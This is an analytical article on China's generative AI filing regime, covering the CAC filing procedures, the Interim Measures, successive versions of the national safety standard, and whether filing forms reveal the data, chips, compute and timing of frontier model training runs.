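# What China's generative AI filings tell the state about frontier model training

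## What the filing regime is and what seeing a training run would mean

In China, a company that wants to offer generative artificial intelligence (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to the public must first pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the national internet regulator. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted 1,245 services, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

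The regulator receives documents in each filing about a service and the model behind it. People who study how governments might oversee the most capable AI systems want to know whether those documents also let the Chinese state follow frontier training, meaning the training runs that aim to produce the most capable general models of their time. A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model to data on a set of chips. A developer can finish one without releasing the model.

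### How a large model is made, and where the filing falls

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer spends weeks or months running trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the program on thousands of chips. At each step the program predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. In fine-tuning, the developer then adjusts the same parameters on a smaller set of example answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions, until the model follows instructions and declines the requests it should. The developer then tests the model and may release it as an app, as a programming interface (API) that other companies' software calls, or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone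 can download and run.

A company files after testing its model and before releasing it. Officials need a working model to question, so the company gives them test accounts. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews in spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. If officials object to the model's answers, the company goes back to fine-tuning, sometimes for several rounds. The pre-training run is already over by then, and its chips are probably in use for the next model, so a filing can inform the state of a run only after it has finished.

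### From news feeds to chatbots

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the filing regime to 2017, when the Communist Party moved against the news and media apps of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, because algorithms decided what their users saw. The resulting rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Providers had to report their algorithms within ten working days of starting such a service, so at first the filing notified the state after launch. The regulations define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a comparison of the Chinese and British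 registers, found that in practice the two phrases cover every AI service open to the public, including chatbots and image generators.

A second set of rules, in force from 10 January 2023, covered synthetic media, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis". Regulators were mainly worried about deepfakes. The rules extended the filing duty to machine-made text, voices, images and video, and to the firms that supply the technology as well as those that run the product. Their timing was poor. Sheehan points out that regulators finalised them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

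The CAC published a draft for generative AI in April 2023 and the final Interim Measures in July. The draft required providers in general to apply for a security assessment before launch, while the final text puts that duty on services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability, as the Library of Congress (2023) noted in its comparison. A more important change for training is in Article 2 of the Interim Measures (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法, 2023), which exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), credit this exemption to public comments on the draft and judge that it greatly lightened the burden on developers at the research stage. Under the exemption, a company can train any model for any length of time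 without filing with the CAC, until it wants to offer one to the public in China.

The Interim Measures refer only to the 2022 filing procedure, but the CAC set up a second, much more demanding track for generative models, with official testing before launch. Pi and colleagues describe the system as pre-market approval because a service may not lawfully operate without a filing number, although the Chinese term for filing, 备案, suggests putting something on record.

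### Three procedures that are easily confused

The algorithm filing procedure dates from 2022. A typical case is the algorithm that picks the next clip in a short-video app. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou [解, 任 and 周], 2026), lists this among the uses covered by the recommendation rules. The company completes the forms on a CAC website, and the review is largely a formality.

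Generative products also go through algorithm filing, which causes much of the confusion. Baidu, the search company, made two algorithm filings for its ERNIE model, one for the consumer app and website and one for the products it sells to businesses. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *China Trends and Developments*, a product that combines a generative component with search and ranking algorithms needs a model filing for the generative component and algorithm filings for the other two. The algorithm register does not follow this division neatly. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms in it in November 2025, and nearly nine in ten were generative.

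Model filing is the full procedure and applies to a public service whose provider trained, fine-tuned or hosts the model itself. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, went through it. In November 2026 the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported that the filing now covered tablets and laptops. A small company that installs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and opens it to the public under its own name would normally need a model filing, even if it trained nothing.

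Application registration is the lighter provincial procedure for a product that calls an already filed model. *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has Your Company Filed Its AI?"), by the lawyers Zhu and Lü (朱 and 吕, 2026), describes a company that used a filed model's API to add a question-and-answer function to its product. The company assumed that the model maker's filing covered it, but local officials disagreed and required the company to correct the problem.

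| Procedure | Where it goes | Security paper | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | CAC's online filing system | Self-assessment of the algorithm | 5,822 (November 2025) |
| Model filing | Provincial office, then the CAC | Full security assessment report | 1,245 (October 2026) |
| Application registration | Provincial office | No assessment report | 955 (October 2026) |

Otherwise a registration takes much the same papers as a model filing, according to a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

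The line between the last two procedures is unclear when a company further trains a filed model. Writing prompts for the model, or connecting it to a store of company documents, does not normally turn a registration into a filing, but substantial fine-tuning may. Zhu and Lü say that no public rule sets the threshold. They advise companies to consider whether the parameters have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed materially and who controls the result. So the 1,245 model filings do not represent 1,245 models trained from scratch, and many of them may derive from a single pre-training run.

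### A regime for public content

All these rules are concerned with what the public reads and sees. Sheehan calls information control a central goal of all three sets, although the 2022 rules also protect delivery workers and restrict price discrimination. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the official tests put content first. The safety standard that providers must meet has the same emphasis. According to a note to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the draft national standard was concerned chiefly with output the Communist Party finds objectionable.

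Pi and colleagues read the model filing more broadly, as covering the model's scale, training data and latent capabilities as well as the service. The additional documents they list only partly support this reading: a service agreement, data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The annotation rules concern training, but the rest mostly concern how the finished product behaves and the terms of its use. A clause in the 2024 standard, which CSET singles out as a notable addition, is better evidence for their view. It requires a supply-chain security assessment of the model's hardware. That brings chips into the filing, but assessing supply security is quite different from asking how many chips a developer used and for how long.

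Anything the state learns about training from the filings is therefore a by-product. A service's reach among the public triggers a filing, so a model that stays inside a laboratory requires none, even if its abilities are unprecedented. The filings could come to reveal more about training, however. Sheehan likens the algorithm registry to scaffolding that regulators can reuse for each new rule, and they have already extended it from news feeds to chatbots.

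### What following a training run would take

A state that set out to follow frontier training would need to know seven things:

1. Who trains the model. The company that runs the job may be a parent, a subsidiary or a contractor of the one whose name is on the app.
2. Where the training happens, which could be one data centre or several, in China or rented abroad.
3. Which chips the developer uses, and how many.
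4. How much compute the run consumes, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP).
5. What data goes in: its sources, its amount, and whether it includes the output of other models.
6. When the run starts and ends.
7. What the finished model can do, including things that its developer never meant to offer as a product, such as breaking into computer systems.

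Some of these facts constrain one another. A common approximation for the compute of a pre-training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (In models that use only part of their parameters for each token, N counts the active part.) The same quantity also equals the number of chips, times the operations that each chip really performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose that a developer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run lasts about 26 days.

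With this arithmetic, officials who know only the size of a model and the amount of its training text can estimate the compute, even if companies don't have to report it. If officials also know which chips the company used and the dates of the run, they can check whether its figures are consistent. The estimate leaves out fine-tuning, failed runs and smaller experiments, which together use a great deal of compute at some developers.

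Timing also matters, because a government that learns of a run before it starts can ask questions, set conditions or refuse permission. If it learns of the run only at release, it can decide only what happens to the finished model. The seventh fact can't be worked out from the first six. Compute is a rough guide to ability, but two models trained with equal compute can differ widely, so somebody has to test for the abilities in question.

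### Published, filed and checked

There is a large difference between facts about a model that the public can read, facts that the regulator merely holds, and facts that the regulator has been able to check.

The CAC's public list of model filings gives little more than the name of the service, the provider, the province and the date. The algorithm register adds a category and a stated purpose, but it has no searchable public version, so Pi and colleagues had to compile its entries from Word documents that the CAC releases in batches. Both lists leave out services still waiting for approval. Bit Wise reports that a company can hardly fail outright, because it adjusts the model and tries again, and that outsiders never learn how often this happens.

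The confidential file holds much more than the public list. Even an algorithm filing must include data sources, model architecture and the logic of the algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. A model filing adds a longer security assessment and test accounts. Outsiders do not see these documents. The 2022 rules, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, forbid people who take part in security assessments from disclosing commercial secrets they learn. The absence of information from the public list is therefore no evidence that the state lacks it.

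The documents the state holds may also be inaccurate. Under the 2022 rules, the authorities must grant an algorithm filing within 30 working days if the materials are complete, so a granted filing does not show that they are accurate. The rules also let the authorities carry out assessments and demand technical and data support from the company. A provider that obtained its filing with false materials loses it, and in grave cases pays a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. That fine is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model, so the more serious penalty is losing the filing, and with it the right to serve the Chinese public. It is hard to say how often officials check whether the documents are accurate. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, but they worked from public materials and could not observe the checks.

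Test accounts narrow this gap only for facts about how the model answers, because an official can type in a forbidden question and see the response. If the company declares that it trained the model on ten trillion tokens of licensed text, the official can't verify that through ordinary conversation with the chatbot. Verifying it would take access to the data, the training logs or the machines.

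## What the law and the safety standard oblige developers to disclose

Chinese officials have some legal grounds for asking about a developer's data and training. The Interim Measures oblige providers to explain their training data to inspectors, and a national safety standard describes the records they should keep on that data. Both apply only to companies that serve the public.

### Whom the Interim Measures bind

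Article 2 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Its research exemption covers industry associations and public cultural bodies as well as companies and universities, and sets no limit on the size or ability of the models they develop. As worded, the exemption should also cover a company that trains a model in China but offers it only to customers abroad, because the company does not serve the public in the mainland.

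The duties about training fall on "providers", whom Article 22 defines as those who offer the service, including through an API. A laboratory therefore takes on these duties when it launches a product. So does a company that builds its product on another firm's model, even if it knows little about how that firm trained the model.

The April 2023 draft may have had a wider scope than the final text. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated its Article 2 as applying to the research, development and use of generative products, and also to the provision of services to the public. The Chinese sentence can equally be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public in China, and the draft contained no exemption to settle the question. If the translators' reading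 is right, the CAC proposed in April to regulate model development itself and dropped the proposal by July. Otherwise, the final text only made explicit a limit already in the draft.

Even the draft's Article 6 required a security assessment only before a company opened a service to the public, so a laboratory with no product would not have had to file anything.

### Duties of conduct and duties to explain

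Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for any personal information in the data. (A base model, or foundation model, is a general model that other developers adapt to their own uses.) Providers must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The draft required providers to be able to guarantee those qualities, which no developer could honestly have done for trillions of tokens from the web. Article 8 adds rules for annotation, the work of labelling examples or rating answers for fine-tuning. The provider must write clear instructions, train the annotators and check samples of their work. Both articles regulate conduct, and a provider can comply with them without telling the state anything.

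Article 17 requires a provider whose service has public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", file its algorithm, and change or cancel the filing when necessary. The article does not mention training or list what the assessment should contain. Those contents come from the safety standard and the filing forms.

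Article 19 contains the actual duty to disclose. When the competent departments inspect a service, the provider must explain on request the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and the mechanisms of its algorithms. It must also give the inspectors necessary technical and data support. The English translation has "models" where the Chinese original has 规模, "scale". The scale of the data is the only quantity connected with training that the Measures explicitly let officials ask for. To estimate training compute from it, officials would also need the parameter count, and would have to argue that an explanation of the algorithm's mechanisms includes that number.

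Regulators other than the CAC can also ask developers for information. The CAC issued the Measures jointly with six other central regulators, according to the Library of Congress, and Article 16 gives supervisory powers to the departments for economic planning, science, industry and public security, among others. Inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential, as under the 2022 rules.

Article 17 of the draft, in the translation by Huang and colleagues, also covered the quality of the training data, the amount of human-annotated data and the "foundational algorithms and technological systems", but only as information that could affect users' trust or choices. The final version omits data quality and the amount of annotation but adds the duty to provide technical and data support. That duty is arguably more useful to an inspector, since it could extend to the data itself.

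Article 19 gives the state limited information about frontier training, because it produces reports only when officials ask for them and allows inspection only of services. The penalties also apply only to services. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 provides for warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the fault, and in serious cases for suspension of the service. The final version dropped the draft's fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

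Article 14 comes closest to requiring providers to report training without being asked. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Officials could learn from this report that the provider had fine-tuned a model, but only when the fine-tuning followed a content failure.

### A standard in four versions

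The detailed requirements are in a safety standard that went through four versions in a year and a half. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) in October 2023 and the finished document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, in February 2024. In May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) proposed turning that document into a national standard. The final text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which was issued on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

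Some of the companies the safety standard governs helped to write it. Its listed drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft, points out that a national standard of this type is only "recommended". It is not legally binding, but it may be binding in practice, because companies need to show compliance to get through the filing. The introduction to the final text confirms that the standard is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. CSET, however, in a note to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace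 their models.

The versions also differ on what a provider must hand over. A chapter of TC260-003 required providers to submit an assessment report when filing. The report had to give a result for every provision, with evidence, and a company that assessed itself needed the signatures of its legal representative, its head of safety assessment and the person responsible for legality. GB/T 45654-2025 has no such chapter. It sets requirements and describes how an assessor should check each one, but it does not require the provider to send the results to anyone. Providers must still submit a report, but that duty now comes from the filing procedure.

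### Thirty-one risks

All the versions are organised around the same list of 31 risks in training data and model output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of the state to spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine or critical infrastructure.

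The list describes bad content. Some dangerous abilities might fall under its broader headings, such as harm to national security, but no item specifically covers whether a model can break into a computer system or help someone make a weapon.

### Records for every source of data

The standard covers data in more detail than any other part of training. Suppose a company wants to train on posts from a large web forum. Under GB/T 45654-2025, it first takes a random sample from the site. If more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks, the company should not collect from the site. After collecting, it samples again and applies the same limit, then filters the whole collection before training.

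The forum's domain name counts as one source, and so does a single data supplier or a single open-source dataset. The company needs different papers depending on where the data came from:

- for open-source data, compliance with the licence, or a separate authorisation;
- for data it gathered or produced itself, collection records, which an assessor checks for a time stamp and the origin;
- for purchased data, a contract and the seller's assurances about source, quality and safety, with supporting documents;
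- for users' conversations, a record that the users agreed.

The data for each language and each medium (text, images, audio, video) must come from several sources. A company that uses data from outside the mainland must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

Under an appendix, the assessor must check at least a tenth of the datasets or transaction records for open-source and purchased data, and at least 1,000 items of self-collected data. The assessor examines 100 of those items again for material whose owner had forbidden collection. An official with all these records could reconstruct much of a model's data, source by source, although several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the traceability rules are hard to enforce.

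The State Administration for Market Regulation issued a companion standard on the same day, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). It also concerns data handling, and it treats pre-training and fine-tuning data separately. For pre-training data, it covers collection, preprocessing and use.

### The sampling thresholds

The company tests its data after assembling and filtering it, and later tests the model's answers. Most of the numbers are the same in the 2024 document and the final standard.

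| Test | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People read a sample of the data | 4,000 items from the whole; 96% must pass | 4,000 items from each medium; 96% must pass |
| Software screens a sample of the data | 10% of the whole; 98% must pass | 10% of each medium; 98% must pass |
| Safety of the model's answers | Three tests of 1,000 questions; 90% must pass | Two tests of 1,000 questions; 90% must pass |
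| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions; it refuses at least 95% | Unchanged |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions; it refuses at most 5% | Unchanged |

All the sample sizes are minimums. The main change is that a developer of a model for text, images, audio and video now has people review at least 16,000 items instead of 4,000. The reduction from three answer tests to two is mostly a reorganization. Earlier versions had people, keyword filters and classifiers (models that sort content into categories) each judge a sample of answers, and the final version merges the keyword and classifier tests into one technical test.

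The manual data test uses a random sample of 4,000 items, which is enough to estimate the share of bad material to within about 0.6 percentage points however large the training set is, so it doesn't indicate the total size. The software test does, because a company must know how much data it has to draw a tenth of it. If the assessment report states the size of that sample, an official can multiply by ten to get the total number of items. But an item may be a single comment or an entire book, so converting that total into tokens, and then into an estimate of compute, would take information that the standard does not require.

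The company writes its own test questions for the model. The main set has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. Two further sets, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses requests it should turn down and answers questions it should answer. The second of these covers subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so that a company can't pass by having the model decline every delicate topic. The company should update all of these sets monthly. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it should update weekly. These sizes have hardly changed since February 2024, but the final standard adds that the question sets must cover every medium and language the service supports. Provincial offices often want more than the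 minimum, according to a compliance firm that Bit Wise cites.

The legal weight of the numbers has changed more than their values. TC260-003 included the sampling tests in the main text as requirements. The May 2024 draft moved them to an appendix "for reference". GB/T 45654-2025 keeps them in the appendix but returns the 90% pass rate for answers to the main text, which also contains the 5% limit on sources.

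### What the drafters took out

Several clauses that bear more directly on frontier training appeared in one version and disappeared from a later one.

| Clause | October 2023 draft | February 2024 | May 2024 draft | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to long-term risks | No | Yes | No | No |
| Base models must be on file | Yes, for research and development | Yes, for services on a third party's model | No | No |
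| Supply-chain assessment of chips and computing power | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| After an important update | Reassess and file again | Reassess | Reassess | Reassess |

The long-term risk clause, in the general provisions of TC260's 2024 document, told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. No other version comes as close to the concerns of frontier AI researchers. The May 2024 draft dropped the clause, and the final standard has nothing in its place. The final standard does add regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and it suggests that developers keep a bank of questions known to draw risky answers from the model. Both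 measures are useful, but a developer can adopt them without testing whether its model can deceive people or design a pathogen.

The loss was limited, because the clause came with no test, threshold or duty to report. The assessment that providers had to submit covered chapters 5 to 8 of the document, and the clause was in chapter 4, so a company could file without mentioning deception or weapons. While it was in force, the clause showed that the drafters had these risks in mind, and a later version could have added a test to it.

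The base-model clause would have had more practical effect. TC260's October 2023 draft barred providers from using a foundation model for research and development unless it was officially on file. Read literally, this would have covered laboratory research, which Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts. The February 2024 version narrowed the clause to services built on a third party's model, which had to be on file already. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, but Bit Wise reports that some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still file successfully if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough and showed that the result complied.

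Such a rule would help a regulator find out who trains large models, because each service built on another firm's model would lead back to a filing by the firm that made or hosted it. The May 2024 draft removed the clause, and the final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, did not restore it. Article 7 still requires base models to come from "lawful sources", which is a looser condition than having a filing number. Under the final standard, providers "should" also tell the public which base model they use, but this is optional and does not affect whether they pass. The October 2023 draft had made this disclosure compulsory for third-party models and had also required a summary for users of details such as the model's architecture and training framework. The final text calls only for summary information about models and algorithms.

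The supply-chain clause lasted longer than either of these and was still in the May 2024 draft. It covered the chips, software, tools and computing power that providers used to train and run the model. Its purpose was to establish whether the supply was stable, an understandable worry for companies under American export controls. Officials would probably have learned from a thorough answer what kind of chips a developer relied on. The final standard omits the clause, so the regulator learns about chips only if the filing form requires that information.

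### When a model changes

A filing describes a model at one moment, and leading developers replace their models several times a year, so whether the state's information stays current depends on what developers must do after an update. The October 2023 draft required a new safety assessment and a new filing after every important update. Since February 2024 the text has required the company only to organise another assessment itself. Under GB/T 45654-2025, an assessor checks that a record exists for each important update, but the company keeps that record.

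No version defines "important". Swapping in a newly pre-trained model would surely qualify, but a month of further fine-tuning that greatly improves the model's programming might not, particularly if its answers to the political test questions stay the same. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers to amend their filings but does not specify which changes to a model require an amendment. A company that reads both rules narrowly could keep an old filing for a service whose model it has since retrained.

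### How far the texts reach

Of the seven facts a state would need to follow a training run, the texts cover only the training data in detail. They cover its sources, licences, languages and whether it comes from China or abroad, as well as its scale if an inspector asks. They have no category for text generated by another model, so a developer that trains on the output of a rival's chatbot would presumably enter it as data that it "produced itself".

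The state learns the developer's identity only in part, because the duties fall on the company that runs the service. The standard requires developers to keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, but logical separation on shared machines is enough, and nobody has to name the data centre. Article 6 of the Interim Measures encourages the use of secure and trustworthy chips and computing power, but does not require anyone to report them. Neither the Measures nor the final standard mentions the compute used in a training run, in FLOP or any other unit.

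The law and the standard also do not require developers to disclose the dates of a training run. Time stamps on collected data are a weak clue, because they show only that training continued after the newest item was collected, and only if the developer used that item. The assessor's instructions in GB/T 45654-2025 also refer to "training records", which in most laboratories would show when a job ran and on how many chips. But the assessor checks them for evidence of safety fine-tuning and backdoor checks, and in most cases works for the developer. An official using Article 19 powers could try to obtain the same records as technical support for an inspection, but only if the model is used in a public service. Neither text gives officials a basis for requesting information about a model that the developer has not released.

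## What the filing papers ask about data, chips and model design

The current safety standard does not cover the chips and computing power behind a model, so officials learn about them from a filing only if the forms have fields for them. The forms are confidential, but the manual for algorithm filing, a city government's guide and practitioners' advice to applicants describe much of their content.

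### The manual for algorithm filing

In August 2022 the CAC released the first thirty entries in its algorithm register, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most entries were a single page with six short answers, and they revealed almost nothing. For example, Weibo, a social media platform, said it compiled its list of trending searches by adding search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplying the total by an interaction rate, a formula an outsider could more or less have guessed.

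Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the user manual on the registry's website, which has screenshots of fields that the published entries leave out. On one page, the company names each open-source dataset and each dataset of its own that it used to train the model, and gives the specific source. It also states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another page, it uploads a self-assessment of the algorithm's security. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry apparently did not give the government direct access to algorithms or their code, contrary to what some observers had believed. They could not establish everything the form covered, because the manual shows only the titles of two further sections, on "algorithm strategy" and on risk prevention.

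An official can learn little about a large language model from the names and sources of its training data alone. A company that writes "Common Crawl", a public archive of billions of web pages, may have trained on a small extract or on most of the archive, and Sheehan and Du describe no field for the amount. They also suspected that the CAC lacked staff who could interpret technical answers. In one meeting, ByteDance employees reportedly "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to make themselves understood. The registry was new then, and the CAC has since accepted more than a thousand model filings, so its staff have presumably learned a good deal.

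Generative products still go through the same online system. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* ("Compliance Filing Guide for Generative AI Services"), by Cui, Fan, Wei and colleagues (崔, 范 and 魏), describes the system's screens. A Beijing legal society supported the team, which last checked its sources in December 2025. The applicant describes the algorithm's data, model, strategy and risk controls. A firm that supplies its technology to others also states who receives the service, how they connect to it and how often the firm provides it. Officials could use those answers to trace some of the links between a model maker and the products that depend on its model. Before submitting, the applicant ticks a box to vouch for the information.

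### The papers for a model filing

Companies get the application form for a model filing from the CAC's provincial office, and some offices want to see the model first. In Beijing, according to Cui and colleagues, a company telephones the office and receives a preliminary information form by email. The company returns the form with an introduction to the model, then waits for officials to test the model in person. They provide the application form only if the model passes. Guangdong's office also holds a preliminary test, attended by two or three of the company's product, compliance and algorithm staff. Cui and colleagues advise them to bring slides about the company and the model. Shanghai's office may receive a technical plan at the start. Officials can therefore learn about a model's design before the company formally files anything, although a slide presentation doesn't give other officials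 a good record to check later.

According to Guangzhou's guide, the preliminary information covers how the algorithm works, what data the company trained it on and how the company screens content. The company then submits the main papers, which on Guangzhou's list are the five appendices that Bit Wise names, plus the application form and a privacy policy.

| Paper | What officials can learn from it about training |
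|---|---|
| Application form | Whether the company built on a filed model; the sources and amount of its data |
| Security assessment report | The amount of each type of data, its sources and legality, and the number of annotators |
| Data annotation rules | How people label examples and check each other's work |
| Service agreement | At most, how the company may use its customers' data |
| Blocked keyword list | Nothing |
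| Test question set | Nothing about the training run itself |

Some provincial offices also ask for documents such as a statement of where the training data came from and what rights the company has to it, the appointment papers of the people responsible for security and technology, and a certificate from the national scheme for grading network security.

Most of the information about data is in the security assessment report, which draws on the records that companies should keep under the safety standard. Cui and colleagues say the report covers the total amount of training text, the amount of each type of data, and whether the company took the data from open sources, gathered it itself or bought it. An official with the report therefore doesn't need to estimate the size of the training set from the size of a test sample. But Cui and colleagues don't specify a unit, and only a number of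 tokens could be used directly in an estimate of compute.

The report also includes the number of labelled items and details of the people who labelled them. A few years ago this information would have been a fair guide to the scale of a developer's fine-tuning, because people wrote or rated most of the examples. It is less useful now that developers do much of this training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. A company could use an enormous amount of compute on such problems and still report a small team of annotators.

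Cui and colleagues also give applicants a timetable for the work before filing: one month to prepare the data, two months to train the model and two months to adjust and test it. They evidently have in mind a company that trains one model to launch one product. A leading laboratory may have several runs going at once and choose later which of the resulting models to release. The papers would describe the model it chose, but the list of papers doesn't require an account of the others.

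The lighter registration for applications adds almost nothing about training. Its form replaces the section on model development with one on the model the product calls, and the company attaches proof of access to that model. Officials learn which products use each filed model, which helps them trace its reach among the public.

### The CAC's own form

The main document in a model filing is the application form for putting a generative AI service online (生成式人工智能(大语言模型)上线备案申请表). A state that wants to follow frontier training runs would care more about whether this form covers the chips and compute used in training than about anything else in the filing papers. Cui and colleagues describe the form's sections in more detail than Guangzhou's guide does.

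The first section identifies the company, the model and the person in charge. The applicant ticks which of six functions the model has: dialogue, text, images, speech, video and code. The applicant then states who the users are and whether the service is meant for sensitive settings such as automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling or critical information infrastructure. If the model serves one industry, such as finance, the company also says so here.

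In the section on model development (模型研制), the company reports whether it used a model already on file and gives the sources and amount of its training and annotation data. The next section, on service and safety, covers inference compute (the chips that run the finished model for users), any third-party cloud or servers, and how the company delivers the service and protects data. The last sections contain the security assessment results and the attachments.

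On this account, officials learn about the chips that run the model for users but nothing about the chips that trained it. Inference chips are a bad proxy for training chips because the number a company needs depends mainly on how many people use its service, and a developer can train a model on one maker's chips and run it on another's. A company with a popular app built on somebody else's open-weight model would therefore look larger than a laboratory with a huge training run and few customers.

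However, Cui and colleagues summarise the form without reproducing it, and their summary does not mention model architecture. This is surprising because they explain that a filing review examines the architecture, and that in Beijing the company's technical staff should describe it in detail. Applicants may describe it only in other filing papers. The summary may equally have left out several fields, including one on training compute, so the absence of compute from the summary is weak evidence that the form does not ask about it.

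### A university's version

A Peking University form for registering large-model projects on campus has a section on the computing power used for training, so it gives a better idea of what a fuller form could look like. In November 2025 the university's network and information office finished drafting safety rules for large models and sent them to the university's AI committee. By May 2026 the university had the registration form, the 校内大模型项目登记表. It is for the university's own teachers and students and has no legal force outside the campus.

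In that section, the project leader enters the number of training chips and their maker. If the team used a third-party cloud or server, the leader also names the provider and ticks whether it is a foreign company, a private Chinese company, a state-owned enterprise or a public institution. The leader then gives the location of the servers, by province for sites in China and by country or region for sites abroad, and can list several. This information would be useful to the state if it came from a commercial laboratory, because Chinese developers have had good reason to rent chips overseas since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese officials otherwise find it hard to notice a training run in a foreign data centre.

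Another field covers the software framework used for training. One option is Huawei's MindSpore, which developers mostly use with Huawei's Ascend chips, so the answer provides a rough check on the entry for the chip maker.

The questions about data are more precise than any described in accounts of the CAC's form. The project leader enters the number of tokens of Chinese text, English text and computer code separately, the number of images, and the hours of audio and video, along with the storage size of each in gigabytes. The leader then repeats this breakdown for data the team gathered itself, for foreign open-source data and for commercial data. For foreign open-source data, the form also requires a complete list of sources and gives Common Crawl, Wikipedia and the Pile (a large public collection of mostly English text) as examples. Domestic open-source data has no table of its own, but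 subtracting the other categories from the total gives the amount.

Like the safety standard, the filing papers have no separate category for text generated by another model, so a team could enter it under "other" or as data it gathered itself.

The university also asks about projects earlier than the CAC does. A team ticks whether its model is in development, being tested or already in service, and gives an expected release date if it isn't out yet. The university can therefore learn of a pre-training project while it is under way, before any national filing is due.

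### How far the likeness goes

The two forms are too similar for coincidence. The university's staff most likely worked from the CAC's form, or from something derived from it. Both forms have a section titled 模型研制. The university's label for third-party clouds and servers (采用第三方云平台或服务器情况) matches, word for word, the one in Cui and colleagues' account of the CAC's form. The university's list of uses also includes automatic control and critical information infrastructure, which would be odd for a campus project but make sense on a national form.

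| Item | CAC form, as Cui and colleagues summarise it | Peking University form |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and whether it is on file | Yes | Yes |
| Sources and amount of training data | Yes | Yes, with tokens by language and source |
| Architecture and training framework | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Number and maker of training chips | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Third-party cloud or servers | Yes, for running the service | Yes, for training |
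| Location of the servers | Not mentioned | Yes, by province or foreign country |
| Number of parameters | Not mentioned | No |
| Dates or chip-hours of the run | Not mentioned | No |

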